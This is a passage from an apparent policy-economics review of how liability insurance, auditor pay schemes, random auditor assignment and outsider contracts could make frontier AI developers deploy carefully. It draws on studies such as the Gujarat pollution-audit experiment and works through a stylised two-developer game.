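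Optimism has a similar effect on care, but insurance is better suited to correcting it. Suppose a developer's managers believe that a fast deployment causes an accident 25% of the time instead of 40%. They choose to go fast because they think it adds only 1.5 to the expected bill. An insurer that knows the true figure charges 1 for a careful deployment and 4 for a fast one, and this difference makes the developer careful whatever its managers believe. But they wouldn't buy the policy willingly. Against a careful rival, they think they would earn 5.5 by going fast uninsured, compared with 5 by being insured and careful.

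Trout expects such optimism to be common in AI. Founders tend to be confident, and the company most willing to deploy early may be the one that most underestimates the danger. Managers also hold their posts for only a few years, so a rare disaster will probably happen after they leave. Insurers specialise in estimating rare losses, and regulators test whether they could survive them. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of surviving the next year. But nobody has much data on large AI accidents, and an insurer that shared the managers' estimate of 25% would charge 2.5 for a fast deployment, too little to deter it.

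Past disasters suggest when insurers are likely to make that mistake. Trout finds that insurers have priced known dangers fairly well, even when the probabilities were uncertain. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and withstood COVID-19 reasonably well, while business interruption insurers had overlooked the danger and suffered heavy losses. Terrorism insurers made the same kind of error before September 2001.

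### What insurers have to see

The tools listed earlier (deductibles, premiums based on risk, monitoring and refusal to cover) all require effort from the insurer. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* explains how they support one another. Deductibles make the customer pay part of each loss, premiums make it bear consequences in later years too, and inspections check whether the promised precautions exist. The memo recommends that insurers respond to small breaches by raising premiums or deductibles instead of cancelling the policy.

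It also warns that insurers will know least when cover first becomes compulsory. They may sort developers by revenue and a basic checklist, which would put those that test thoroughly in the same class as those that don't. In the running example, an insurer that covered one careful and one fast developer at a single price would charge each 2.5, which is 1.5 too much for the careful developer and 1.5 too little for the fast one. The careful developer would then gain 2 by going fast as well, at least until the insurer raised the price.

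Crude pricing can still reduce how much developers deploy. Legal economists distinguish the level of care, such as how cautiously someone drives, from the level of activity, such as how many miles they drive. Trout argues that premiums based on a company's size and the industries it serves could discourage excessive deployment even if they didn't reward careful testing. In the second row of the table, a developer that faces a flat premium of 4 expects to earn −1 when both go fast, so it might prefer not to deploy at all. That would prevent some accidents, but society would also lose systems that would have been worth deploying with care.

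Insurers do more to prevent harm when a policy exposes them to large losses. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get far more attention than others. For a small policy on a new risk, an insurer can wait for claims and then adjust its prices, but if one claim is catastrophic, waiting could ruin the insurer. Specialists also tend to do better than general insurers. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects power plants and bases its premiums partly on the inspections. Insurance does less to prevent harm when claims come long after the harm occurs. The costly asbestos lawsuits came decades after the exposure, too late for a higher premium to change anyone's behaviour.

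The legal rule also matters, because an insurer can reduce claims without reducing harm. Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only if it was careless, and Trout observes that courts often judge care by industry practice. An insurer may then prefer to help its customers document that they met a low standard, and it has little interest in research that would raise that standard. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care, so the insurer has more reason to save money by preventing accidents. The running example assumes strict liability.

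Insurance can also affect how much a developer has to pay for an accident. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* reports that claimants look for defendants who can pay. For instance, after firms had to disclose what they paid for directors' liability insurance, courts dismissed a larger share of shareholder lawsuits, which suggests that visible cover had attracted weak claims. In experiments with mock juries, insurance had at most a weak or inconsistent effect on the size of awards. If cover raised the average cost of an accident from 10 to 12, premiums priced by care would rise to 1.2 for a more careful developer and 4.8 for a less careful one. Developers would have a stronger reason to be careful, but they would also pay for more harm than they cause.

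### Do insurers really act like regulators?

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers do much of the work of a regulator. Trout summarises their reasons for expecting insurers to prevent accidents as well as charge for them. Once an insurer has sold a policy, each accident it prevents adds to its profit. Lower losses also let it cut prices and attract customers. A customer's willingness to accept safety measures is also evidence that the customer is a good risk.

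Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). As Trout reports, they point out that an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a competitor that can charge less because it didn't bear that cost. They also argue that a deductible is an absence of insurance, so insurers shouldn't get credit for any care it produces. The running example supports this second argument, because a developer that must pay the first 7 of each loss is careful because of the 7, and the 3 that the insurer pays only weakens its incentive.

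Trout concedes part of this but replies that even small deductibles can change behaviour a good deal, because people don't respond in strict proportion to their cover. Both sides agree that insurers sometimes reduce harm, and Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can be effective. They disagree mainly about how often insurers reduce harm.

Car insurance provides evidence for both views. In one American study that Trout cites, drivers could let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to accept, and those who did became 30% safer still. But a 2004 study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found strong evidence that insuring more drivers led to moral hazard. The two results are compatible because monitoring made the price depend on how people drove, much as in the fourth row of the table. Insuring more drivers doesn't necessarily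 do that.

Pollution insurance shows a similar split. By Trout's account, cover for small, frequent releases has sometimes increased pollution and at best reduced it slightly. Cover for severe accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, appears to have reduced harm, which fits the framework's prediction about catastrophic risks. That prediction is less certain to hold for AI, because an inspector can check a storage tank for known faults, but nobody may have thought to test for the most dangerous faults in a new model.

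Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, since it also covers fast-changing software and losses that can hit many customers at once. It has done well financially. In 2017, the WannaCry attack caused about $60 million in insured losses and NotPetya about $3 billion, yet cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims that year. Losses rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes mainly to side effects of the pandemic, and later returned to their earlier levels.

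We can learn little from those figures about whether customers became safer. In the second row of the table, the insurer breaks even while both developers rush. Cyber insurers also protected themselves by setting low coverage limits and excluding many catastrophes. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose 2025 work Trout discusses, find that these insurers struggle to price the risk of an individual company. They also find that insurers help customers hire lawyers who keep damaging information hidden, which lowers liability but can increase the danger. Some insurers do require specific precautions, such as a second proof of identity at login. An AI insurer could require known defences against particular attacks, but such checklists are less useful against dangers nobody has identified yet.

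Trout uses the sceptics' evidence to design a legal insurance requirement. Only the few most advanced developers would have to insure, against named catastrophes and with limits of $2 billion or more. Trout argues that a broad requirement, with limits around $100 million and many permitted exclusions, would achieve little. Developers couldn't use their own insurance subsidiaries, which would share the parent company's reasons to rush. Trout expects a single specialised insurer to result, preferably one that the developers own together. Trout's employer sells AI insurance, although it didn't fund the research. The proposal also rests on analogies with other industries, since no large AI accident has yet tested it.

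### Liability, profit and safety spending

In the running example, care is all or nothing, and a developer can always afford it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) lets companies choose how much to spend. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. When the model causes an accident, the firms face fines or a damaged reputation. Both the provider and the firms can buy more safety training, which makes accidents less likely. The analysis covers everyday errors but not catastrophes.

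Each firm adds its own safety training to the provider's until the total reaches (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)). If the provider's training already exceeds that level, the firm adds none. In this formula, b is the cost of accidents before extra training, λ is the price of training, and β measures how quickly accidents fall as training increases. The factor A measures how much profit the firm loses when its costs rise, so it is larger for a firm that sells more.

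If β is 1 and the firms do some of the training themselves, doubling the cost of accidents, for example through heavier fines, raises the total by 41%. It also raises each firm's combined bill for accidents and training by at least 41%, which reduces its profit. Liability therefore gives firms more reason to invest but leaves them less money to do it with. In Tsoy's model, strict regulation can reduce profits so far that firms stop using the model or the provider leaves the market. Evidence from other industries gives the theory some support. Trout reports that firms with low profit margins in those industries have had less safe products or more injuries at work.

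Tsoy finds that competition affects safety in two opposite ways. A safer firm has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so firms spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. By the paper's formulas, with β at 1 and moderately similar products, the total that firms aim for exceeds the level that maximises joint profit by 15% with two firms and by 53% with five. But each firm sells less when there are five than when there are two, so it gains less from lowering its costs and aims for a total 17% lower. Competition promotes safety here because each firm pays for its own accidents, whereas in the running example without liability, the public bears the losses and competition reduces safety.

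In the main model, the provider, the party most like a frontier developer, pays nothing for accidents. It profits from safety only by charging the firms more for access. Because bargaining gives it only part of the benefit, it may invest too little in safety. Tsoy reports similar results when the provider is liable.

Suppose we add an insurer to the model, and it covers three-quarters of every firm's accident costs for a premium that doesn't depend on safety. Each firm then acts as if b were a quarter as large. The model's formula implies that, with β at 1, total safety training halves, as long as the firms still do some of it themselves. With full cover, neither the firms nor the provider would have a reason to exceed the model's basic level of safety. If the premium instead rose and fell with each firm's expected accidents, the firms would still bear the whole cost, and investment wouldn't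 fall.

### Pricing a loss and preventing it

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) simulates insurance for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as editing code or changing a database. It argues that insurers shouldn't set one price for each AI product, because an action that is harmless in a test can be ruinous in a bank. Its method prices each task separately, based on the customer, the kind of work and a record of the agent's actions.

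In a simulated set of customers, this reduced the average pricing error from about $17,700 to $569 per task. Under a single price for everyone, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and subsidised financial firms. The overcharged customers then dropped out, which raised the average risk of those who stayed and therefore the premium. In the two-developer example above, the careful customer also overpaid but had to stay insured.

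The largest losses fell only when the insurer's assessment triggered a check before a risky action, as well as setting an accurate price. In 1,000 records of real coding agents, such checks reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. They required reviewing 18.8% of tasks, compared with 51.3% for a panel of AI reviewers that gave the same protection.

This result doesn't contradict the fourth row of the table, where price alone makes developers careful. A developer that knows the prices in advance can change its conduct to earn a lower premium, but the customers in Xu and colleagues' study can't, because the study replays recorded behaviour. The finding does show that an insurer would need the right to stop a deployment before harm occurred if developers ignored its prices, or if the gain from speed exceeded any fair difference in premium. The dollar figures are rough because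 the losses come from scenarios based on public incidents, not from insurance claims.

Xu and colleagues also limit their method to agents with a defined job and restricted permissions, because only then can an insurer compare one case with another. They consider the method unable to insure an unrestricted general-purpose agent. A business could therefore insure an agent that only reviews contracts, but there would still be no comparable record for pricing the liability of the developer whose general-purpose model the agent uses.

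## Can an auditor be paid by results?

An insurer that charges careful developers less and a regulator that blocks hasty deployments both need to know how careful a developer was, and both usually rely on an auditor to find out. But an auditor can save money by doing little work, and can please the developer by signing a favourable report. Whether it does either depends largely on how it is paid.

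### What the fee can depend on

Suppose an auditor knows whether a developer in the running example was careful or fast. The auditor can pass the developer, which allows deployment, or fail it, which stops deployment. The table shows what the auditor expects to earn under four contracts.

| Auditor's pay | Passes a fast developer | Fails a fast developer | Passes a careful developer | Fails a careful developer |
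|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for each pass | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 for each violation reported | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 unless an accident follows | 1.2 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Two-part: 2 for a pass with no accident, 1.5 for a fail | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

If nobody checks its reports, an auditor paid for passes will pass everyone, and one paid for reporting violations will fail everyone. Pay that depends only on accidents also leads the auditor to fail everyone, because a blocked system can't cause an accident. The two-part contract makes honest reporting the auditor's best choice, as long as it pays between 1.2 and 1.8 for a fail. The auditor expects 1.2 from passing a fast developer and 1.8 from passing a careful one, so it earns more by failing the fast developer and passing the careful one.

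Professional rules forbid most contracts that pay financial auditors by results. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission doesn't treat an accountant as independent if the fee depends on the finding, and the international ethics code for accountants also bans contingent audit fees. Investors and lenders rely on audit reports because they can't easily check a company's accounts themselves. They would have little reason to trust a clean report if the auditor earned more by issuing one. The American rule exempts fees that courts or other public authorities set, which a client can't use to buy a result.

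A flat fee doesn't remove the problem if the client chooses the auditor, because a strict auditor may lose next year's fee. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) point out that American reforms have left this arrangement in place. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors regularly, but the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act didn't require it. Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives, so they tested one.

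### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution three times a year. The state could withdraw an auditor's certificate for false reporting, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

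Working with the state's pollution regulator, Duflo and colleagues studied 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. These were the back-checks.
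- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

This accuracy pay depends on how one measurement compares with another, not on the verdict or a later accident, so nobody has to wait for something to go wrong.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors also reported 73% of plants in a narrow range just below the limit, where back-checks found only 19%. Across all pollutants, audits were 29 percentage points more likely than back-checks to show a reading within the limit. The new rules reduced that gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at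 the plants under the new rules, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the whole change.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator penalized the dirtiest plants most heavily. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit.

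The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction. A few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. They tentatively estimate the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

The experiment can't show how much accuracy pay contributed, because every plant under the new rules received the whole package. Reported pollution at those plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when accuracy pay began. This suggests that the pay had some effect, but something else could have changed at the same time.

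3ie, which supported the study, reports that Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking in January 2015. In *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, J-PAL considers it reasonable to expect similar results from adapted reforms in other industries. Duflo and colleagues are more cautious. They suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as they would at a frontier AI developer. Back-checks also require something that two teams can measure in the same way, such as waste water. Two careful teams may disagree about whether an AI model is dangerous.

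### The price of a false report

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2012), an earlier draft of the paper by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, contains a simple model of why such reforms work. A polluting plant can clean up, accept an honest report and pay a fine, or buy a false report. An auditor that files a false report gains a reputation for leniency, which attracts clients, but with probability q the regulator finds out and bars the auditor from the market. The lowest price the auditor will accept for a false report, on top of the normal fee, is qV − ΔV, where V is the value of a lenient auditor's future business and ΔV is the part of that value that comes from being lenient.

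Suppose V is 10, ΔV is 2 and the fine is also 2. If nobody checks reports, the price of a false report is −2, so the auditor will accept less than its normal fee to file one. A plant will prefer to pay the fine only if the price exceeds 2, which requires a detection rate above 40%.

Random assignment with a fixed fee halves that rate. The plant can no longer offer more for a favourable report, so the auditor weighs only the expected loss of 10q against the gain of 2. It reports honestly once q reaches 20%. An accuracy bonus worth 10, which a dishonest auditor would lose if caught, lowers the required rate to 10%.

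Even then, an honest report makes a plant clean up only if that costs less than the fine. Similarly, a developer in the running example gains 2 by going fast, so an honest auditor makes it careful only if it loses more than 2 on average by failing the audit.

### When one side can threaten the other

The draft also notes that plants could still have paid auditors secretly. Both sides gained in the secret deals described earlier, such as the one between a developer and the holder of its bond. But an auditor might also demand money by threatening to report a violation that never happened.

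Suppose a failed audit costs a developer 5, and the auditor demands 4 to pass the developer whether it was careful or fast. If its rival is careful, the developer keeps 2 of its payoff of 6 by being careful, or 4 of its payoff of 8 by going fast. Going fast is again worth 2 more, so the audit no longer encourages care.

Threats can also come from the firm. *Regulatory mechanism design with extortionary collusion* (Mookherjee and Tsumagari, 2023) studies a regulator that hires a supervisor to report on a firm. The firm knows its costs exactly, while the supervisor has only partial information about them. Both report to the regulator and can make a secret deal about what to report. Either side can commit to sending a report that hurts the other if the other refuses the deal. In most earlier models, each side sends whatever report suits it best after a refusal. Mookherjee and Tsumagari don't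 model why anyone would carry out such a threat, but they have in mind parties that deal with each other often and want to protect their reputations.

Without these threats, the regulator doesn't care whether the firm or the supervisor has more bargaining power. With them, a supervisor weaker than the firm is worthless to the regulator, because the firm knows everything the supervisor knows and can take all of its gains and dictate the report. A stronger supervisor can be useful because it doesn't know the firm's exact costs. It therefore can't tell how much the firm would give up, which makes a secret deal harder to reach. However, an earlier version of the work found that once the supervisor is the stronger side, giving it even more power makes it less valuable to the regulator.

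Penalties for conflicting reports can make extortion worse. If the regulator fines a supervisor whose report contradicts the firm's, the firm can extort the supervisor by threatening to contradict its report. Mookherjee and Tsumagari show that the regulator can prevent this by giving the supervisor an extra reporting option that guarantees the supervisor a minimum payoff whatever the firm reports.

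They argue that bargaining power helps explain the results in Gujarat, where random assignment stopped plants from choosing among competing auditors. They also cite Silvia Vanutelli's 2020 study of an Italian reform that began in 2011 and assigned auditors of municipal budgets at random instead of letting mayors choose them. Under the reform, towns collected more property tax and ran larger surpluses, and the effects were larger where the risk of corruption was higher. A large AI developer choosing among small audit firms would also have more bargaining power than the auditors.

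The model deals with hidden costs, though, not hidden effort such as careful testing. In Khalil and colleagues' 2010 model of hidden effort, a well-informed supervisor can be worth hiring even if the firm has all the bargaining power.

### Paying for catches or for deterrence

A government that pays auditors itself must still decide what to reward. In *Both eyes open*, Bova and colleagues compare two ways to pay private regulators that oversee AI developers. A "bounty incentive" pays a regulator only when it catches unsafe work. A "vigilant incentive" pays it unless the government discovers that it missed unsafe work.

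Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good tests, which cost it 1 and catch an unsafe developer 60% of the time. Cheap tests cost nothing extra and catch nobody. Developers see the regulator's choice before deciding how to work. The table shows a regulator's earnings when either incentive is worth 1.2.

| How developers behave | Bounty, good tests | Bounty, cheap tests | Vigilant, good tests | Vigilant, cheap tests |
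|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if tests are good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The schemes differ most when developers work safely only if the tests are good. Good tests then deter all unsafe work, so regulators who use them catch no one and earn no bounty, however large it is. Regulators offered a bounty therefore choose cheap tests, and developers work unsafely. The vigilant incentive pays regulators for deterring unsafe work, so good tests are worthwhile as long as the payment exceeds their extra cost of 1.

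Bova and colleagues then simulate 50 regulators and 50 developers that copy their more successful peers. In their main case, unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work and has a 60% chance of ending in disaster. Under bounties, regulators stop investing in good tests and developers remain unsafe. Under vigilant incentives, many but not all regulators invest. If developers become safe out of habit, a regulator earns 1.2 with cheap tests and 0.2 with good ones, so regulators grow complacent and unsafe work can return.

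A larger payment would reduce this problem. Above about 2.8, good tests are profitable even when every developer is unsafe. But regulators would then also slow developers down when the risk is low enough that, in the model, society gains from speed. Bova and colleagues find that this is less of a concern when the harm to outsiders is large, as it is in the running example.

Bounties fail completely only if developers can see how hard the auditor works. Suppose a developer must choose its pace without knowing whether its auditor will do a proper audit, which costs 0.2 and catches half of fast developers. The bounty is 2 and the developer's fine is 5. In equilibrium, the auditor does a proper audit 80% of the time and the developer goes fast 20% of the time. Doubling the bounty means the developer goes fast only 10% of the time, but no bounty can reduce this to zero, because if developers never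 went fast, the auditor would earn no bounties and have no reason to audit properly.

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, find that rewards for catching unsafe developers weaken in the same way as fewer developers are unsafe. In their model, if diligence costs a regulator 1 and each catch earns it a net 5, diligence is worthwhile only while more than 20% of developers are unsafe, even if every user adopts the AI system. If users reject AI systems whose regulator has a bad reputation, a careless regulator loses money even when every developer behaves well, because its funding depends on adoption. This works only if users know the regulator's record and care about the harm from unsafe systems.

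### Guarantees for advice

A vigilant incentive resembles a guarantee, because the regulator loses its payment if its work turns out to be wrong. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) studies guarantees between an adviser who knows the facts and someone who acts on the advice. Before the facts are settled, either side can promise to pay the other, or simply to give up money, in amounts that depend on the action taken and on the facts, which everyone can verify later.

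One of Geffner's examples can be read as an audit. An AI system is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and only the auditor knows which. A buyer decides whether to approve it.

| System | Auditor and buyer earn if approved | Auditor and buyer earn if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 and 4 | 0 and 0 |
| Flawed | 4 and 0 | 0 and 2 |

The auditor always wants approval, so the buyer learns nothing from its advice. The buyer approves everything and earns 2 on average, while the auditor earns 4. Suppose the auditor promises to give up 5 if the buyer approves a flawed system, and the buyer promises to give up 12 in the same case. The auditor then does best by giving honest advice, and the buyer follows it. Neither has to give up anything, because the buyer no longer approves flawed systems.

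The buyer's average earnings rise to 3, but the auditor's fall to 2, so their total drops from 6 to 5. The auditor still offers the guarantee because, given the buyer's promise, the buyer would reject everything without reliable advice, and the auditor would earn nothing. Honest advice lowers the total because rejecting a flawed system costs the auditor 4 and gains the buyer only 2. If approving a flawed system also harmed the public by more than 2, honest advice would raise the total for society.

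The order of the promises matters too. Geffner proves that if the adviser commits first, the total is at least as high as under always approving or always rejecting, whichever is better. If the person who acts on the advice commits first, there is always an equilibrium with the highest possible total, but other equilibria may be worse than having no promises. A regulator that publishes its terms before auditors make their offers could therefore get the best result, but this isn't guaranteed. These theorems assume that the facts always come to light and that both sides can pay whatever they promise.

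### When disasters are rare

Those assumptions are least realistic for rare disasters. A flawed AI system may run for years without an accident, so nobody may learn that the auditor was wrong. Suppose an auditor's work cuts the risk of disaster from 2% to 1%, and the auditor must return $5 million in fees if a disaster happens. Doing the work saves the auditor an average of $50,000 (1% of $5 million). If the work costs more than that, an auditor that cares only about money will skip it. For $1 million of extra work to be worthwhile, the auditor would have to stand to lose more than $100 million in a disaster.

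The two-part contract becomes fragile for the same reason. If it pays $5 million for a pass that isn't followed by a disaster, the payment for a fail must lie between $4.9 million and $4.95 million. A small error in estimating the risk would lead the auditor to pass everyone or fail everyone. Luck also hides poor work, since a careless auditor with ten clients has about an 82% chance of seeing no disaster, compared with 90% for a careful one.

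Holding back fees for longer puts more money at stake. If the auditor could lose its fees from ten such audits at once, careful work on each would be worth $500,000 to it. But an auditor that discounts future income by 8% a year values a payment due in ten years at less than half its amount, so it would demand higher fees. It would also have to pay its staff in the meantime.

Making the auditor liable for damages helps only up to the value of its assets. If careful work lowered the chance of a $2 billion disaster by one percentage point, it would save $20 million in expected damages for an auditor that could pay in full, but only $300,000 for one with assets of $30 million. An insurer that covered the $2 billion would expect to save $20 million, so it could profitably spend several million on a good audit.

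Back-checks can also give auditors a stronger incentive to work carefully, even if no disaster occurs. Suppose independent experts repeat a fifth of all audits and recognise careless work half the time. A careless auditor then has a 10% chance of losing its $5 million, so careful work is worth $500,000 to it, ten times as much as when the fee depends only on disasters.

### Who should hire the auditor?

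Some proposals for governing frontier AI would rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that the state licenses to certify that developers meet safety goals it sets. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets", and Dean Ball has argued for a version called "private governance". As summarised by Gabriel Weil, the law professor who wrote the AI Frontiers essay discussed earlier, supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than the companies that build it, and that fixed rules can't keep up with the technology. They expect competing verifiers to be closer to the technology and able to keep their standards current.

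Weil objects that developers would usually choose and pay their verifiers, which creates a conflict of interest. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies issuing securities could shop for a favourable rating. Some proposals would also protect certified developers from lawsuits, which would encourage them to do only what the certificate requires, even if other measures would reduce risk more cheaply. Supporters answer that the state could withdraw a lenient verifier's licence. Weil replies that a state with enough expertise to do this reliably would have much less need for private verifiers.

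The Gujarat experiment supports Weil's concern about choice, because the threat of losing a certificate didn't keep auditors honest when plants selected them. But it also weakens Weil's reply, because the reform didn't require the state to judge every audit itself. Instead, the researchers assigned auditors at random and independent engineers repeated a fifth of the measurements. Verification organisations could work under similar rules if outside experts could repeat their tests.

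The tests must also be hard to game. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies licences that tie a developer's revenue to its test results, so that a developer expecting to fail has no reason to enter the market. It proves that such a scheme can keep out every non-compliant developer and retain every compliant one only if no mixture of failing systems can pass. Suppose a rule allows an error rate of at most 35% for each of two groups of users. One model has a 10% error rate for the first group and 50% for the second, and another model has the reverse. Each fails alone, but a service that picks between them at random has a 30% error rate for both groups, so even an honest auditor would have to approve it.

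Supporters of verification organisations often cite Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies the safety of consumer products and is paid by manufacturers. Weil points out that it began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. Manufacturers can pay for the tests today because the people a product might hurt are usually its buyers, who want an honest safety mark. But an AI system that attacks a stranger's computers may not hurt its buyer. This difference also weakens Alalawi and colleagues' hope that users will punish careless regulators.

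Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurers hire the auditors. The auditor could then earn a flat fee, since the insurer would want to know the true risk. Weil's model is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars. Insurers fund it, so it doesn't lose a client when it gives a car a poor rating. But car insurers can compare the ratings with the many claims they handle each year, whereas an AI insurer might have no large accident to learn from.

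Weil accepts that this arrangement fails for the most extreme risks. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, which is more than any insurer could pay, so for a disaster of that size an insurer would have no more at stake than an ordinary auditor. Weil would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. Weil also expects the precautions that reduce insurable losses, such as better security against model theft, to make extreme disasters less likely. That is plausible where both kinds of harm start with the same failure, but an insurer has little reason to pay an auditor to look for dangers that could never lead to a payout.

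## When does the outsider take the gains or cause losses?

An outsider that helps developers to be careful will charge for it, and may charge a lot if nobody else offers the service. Economists use the word rent for what the outsider earns beyond the minimum it needs to take part. Rent can be harmless, like the earlier fee of 2.9, which left both developers careful. But an outsider can also earn rent by threatening to make a developer worse off or by keeping better competitors out.

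### What an outsider can charge for care

Suppose an outsider offers both developers in the running example the bond of 10 per accident at its fair price, with an all-or-nothing clause. Each developer earns 6 if both sign and 3 if either refuses, so the outsider can charge each of them a signing fee of up to 3. If it charges the full 3, it collects 6, which is the developers' whole gain, and the social total is still 10.

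Without the clause, a developer whose rival signs earns 8 by refusing and 6 by signing, so the outsider must pay each developer at least 2 to sign. The outsider then pays out 4 in total instead of collecting 6.

*Contracting with Externalities* (Segal 1999) explains this difference in general terms. One party offers contracts to several others, and each contract affects people who didn't sign it. The offering party can charge each signer at most the signer's payoff minus what the signer would get by refusing while everyone else signed. In the running example, two careful developers earn 12 between them. Their payoffs from refusing add up to 16 without the clause and 6 with it, so the outsider gets −4 without the clause and 6 with it.

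A bond for care benefits a rival that refuses to sign. Segal shows that separate offers tend to produce too few contracts in such cases. Suppose the outsider is a fund that compensates accident victims. Two bonds would cut its expected bill from 8 to 2, so it would pay 4 for them. If it covered only half of the harm, it would save 3 and wouldn't pay 4, so the race would go on even though ending it would raise the social total by 12. The fund would pay for the bonds only if it bore at least two-thirds of the harm.

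Keeping the separate offers secret wouldn't change these prices. A rival's care is worth 5 to a developer whether that developer is careful or fast, and Segal proves that public and secret offers lead to the same contracts when payoffs have this structure.

Segal also proves that when contracts benefit those who refuse, the most profitable offer is one that requires everyone's acceptance. This offer gives the parties the highest total payoff, because an outsider that can take the whole gain profits most when the gain is largest. The outsider can also remove the risk that both developers refuse. Suppose it charges 2.9 if both sign, and promises 0.1 to a developer that signs alone. Signing then earns 3.1 whatever the rival does, while refusing earns 3, so both sign and the outsider never pays the 0.1.

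This works less well with many developers. If each of ten developers has a 5% chance of failing to sign for some unrelated reason, such as a merger or a lawsuit, all ten sign only about 60% of the time. An outsider could relax the clause to allow a few missing signatures, but then a developer could refuse to sign and probably still benefit from the others' care. Segal proves that with enough parties and enough random failures, each party treats its own signature as irrelevant, and the contract no longer produces the efficient result.

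### What a promise costs

The payment of 2 also follows from a theorem in *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011). The paper studies an outsider that can promise rewards that depend on what the players do, but can't punish anyone or change the rules of the game. The outsider wants to bring about a particular outcome, whatever the players believe about each other. The least it must pay is the sum of the most that each player could gain by departing from that outcome while the others stick to it. For "both careful", each developer could gain 2 by going fast, so the outsider must pay 4 in total.

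An outsider can therefore get an outcome for free if and only if it is already an equilibrium. This is why an outsider could resolve the earlier stag hunt by promising 2.1 that it never had to pay. Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that the outsider can see what the players do and that the players trust it to pay. They also find that getting a chosen outcome for free is generally impossible when players have private information.

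The outsider may also be unable to base payments on the rival's conduct. Li (2025), in *Contracting against Non-contractible Outsider*, analyses a party that can contract with only one of two competitors, such as a government that subsidises a domestic firm facing a foreign one. This party has to give up extra money to rule out bad equilibria.

In the stag hunt, whether the outsider gains or loses depends on what A expects B to do. Suppose A can be careful only by using the outsider's testing service, and the outsider has no contract with B. If A expects B to be careful, care earns A 6 and speed earns 5, so the outsider can charge up to 1. If A expects B to go fast, care earns 1 and speed earns 3, so the outsider must pay A slightly more than 2 to use the service. To be certain of the good outcome, the outsider has to make that payment even though B will turn out to be careful, so A collects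 the rent.

Outsiders can also use free promises for worse purposes. In the earlier game of chicken, "A fast, B careful" is already an equilibrium, so an outsider can bring it about for free. An investor could promise A 3 in rescue funding if both developers go fast. A would then do better by going fast, getting 7 instead of 5 if B is careful and 3 instead of 2 if B goes fast. B would therefore be careful, and the investor would pay nothing.

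The investor could auction this promise. The developer that wins it earns 7 before paying for it and the other earns 2, so each will bid up to 5. The winner pays the investor 5, which leaves both developers with 2. If they would otherwise have chosen their pace at random, each could have expected 3.5. Both end up worse off because a developer that refuses to bid must face a rival that holds the promise. In Segal's analysis, which also covers this case, when a contract harms those who lack it, the outsider does best by threatening to give it to the rivals of anyone who refuses.

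The investor gains what the developers lose. Society doesn't necessarily lose, because the auction, like the earlier prize for deploying first, prevents both developers from rushing.

### Paying to avoid a harmful offer

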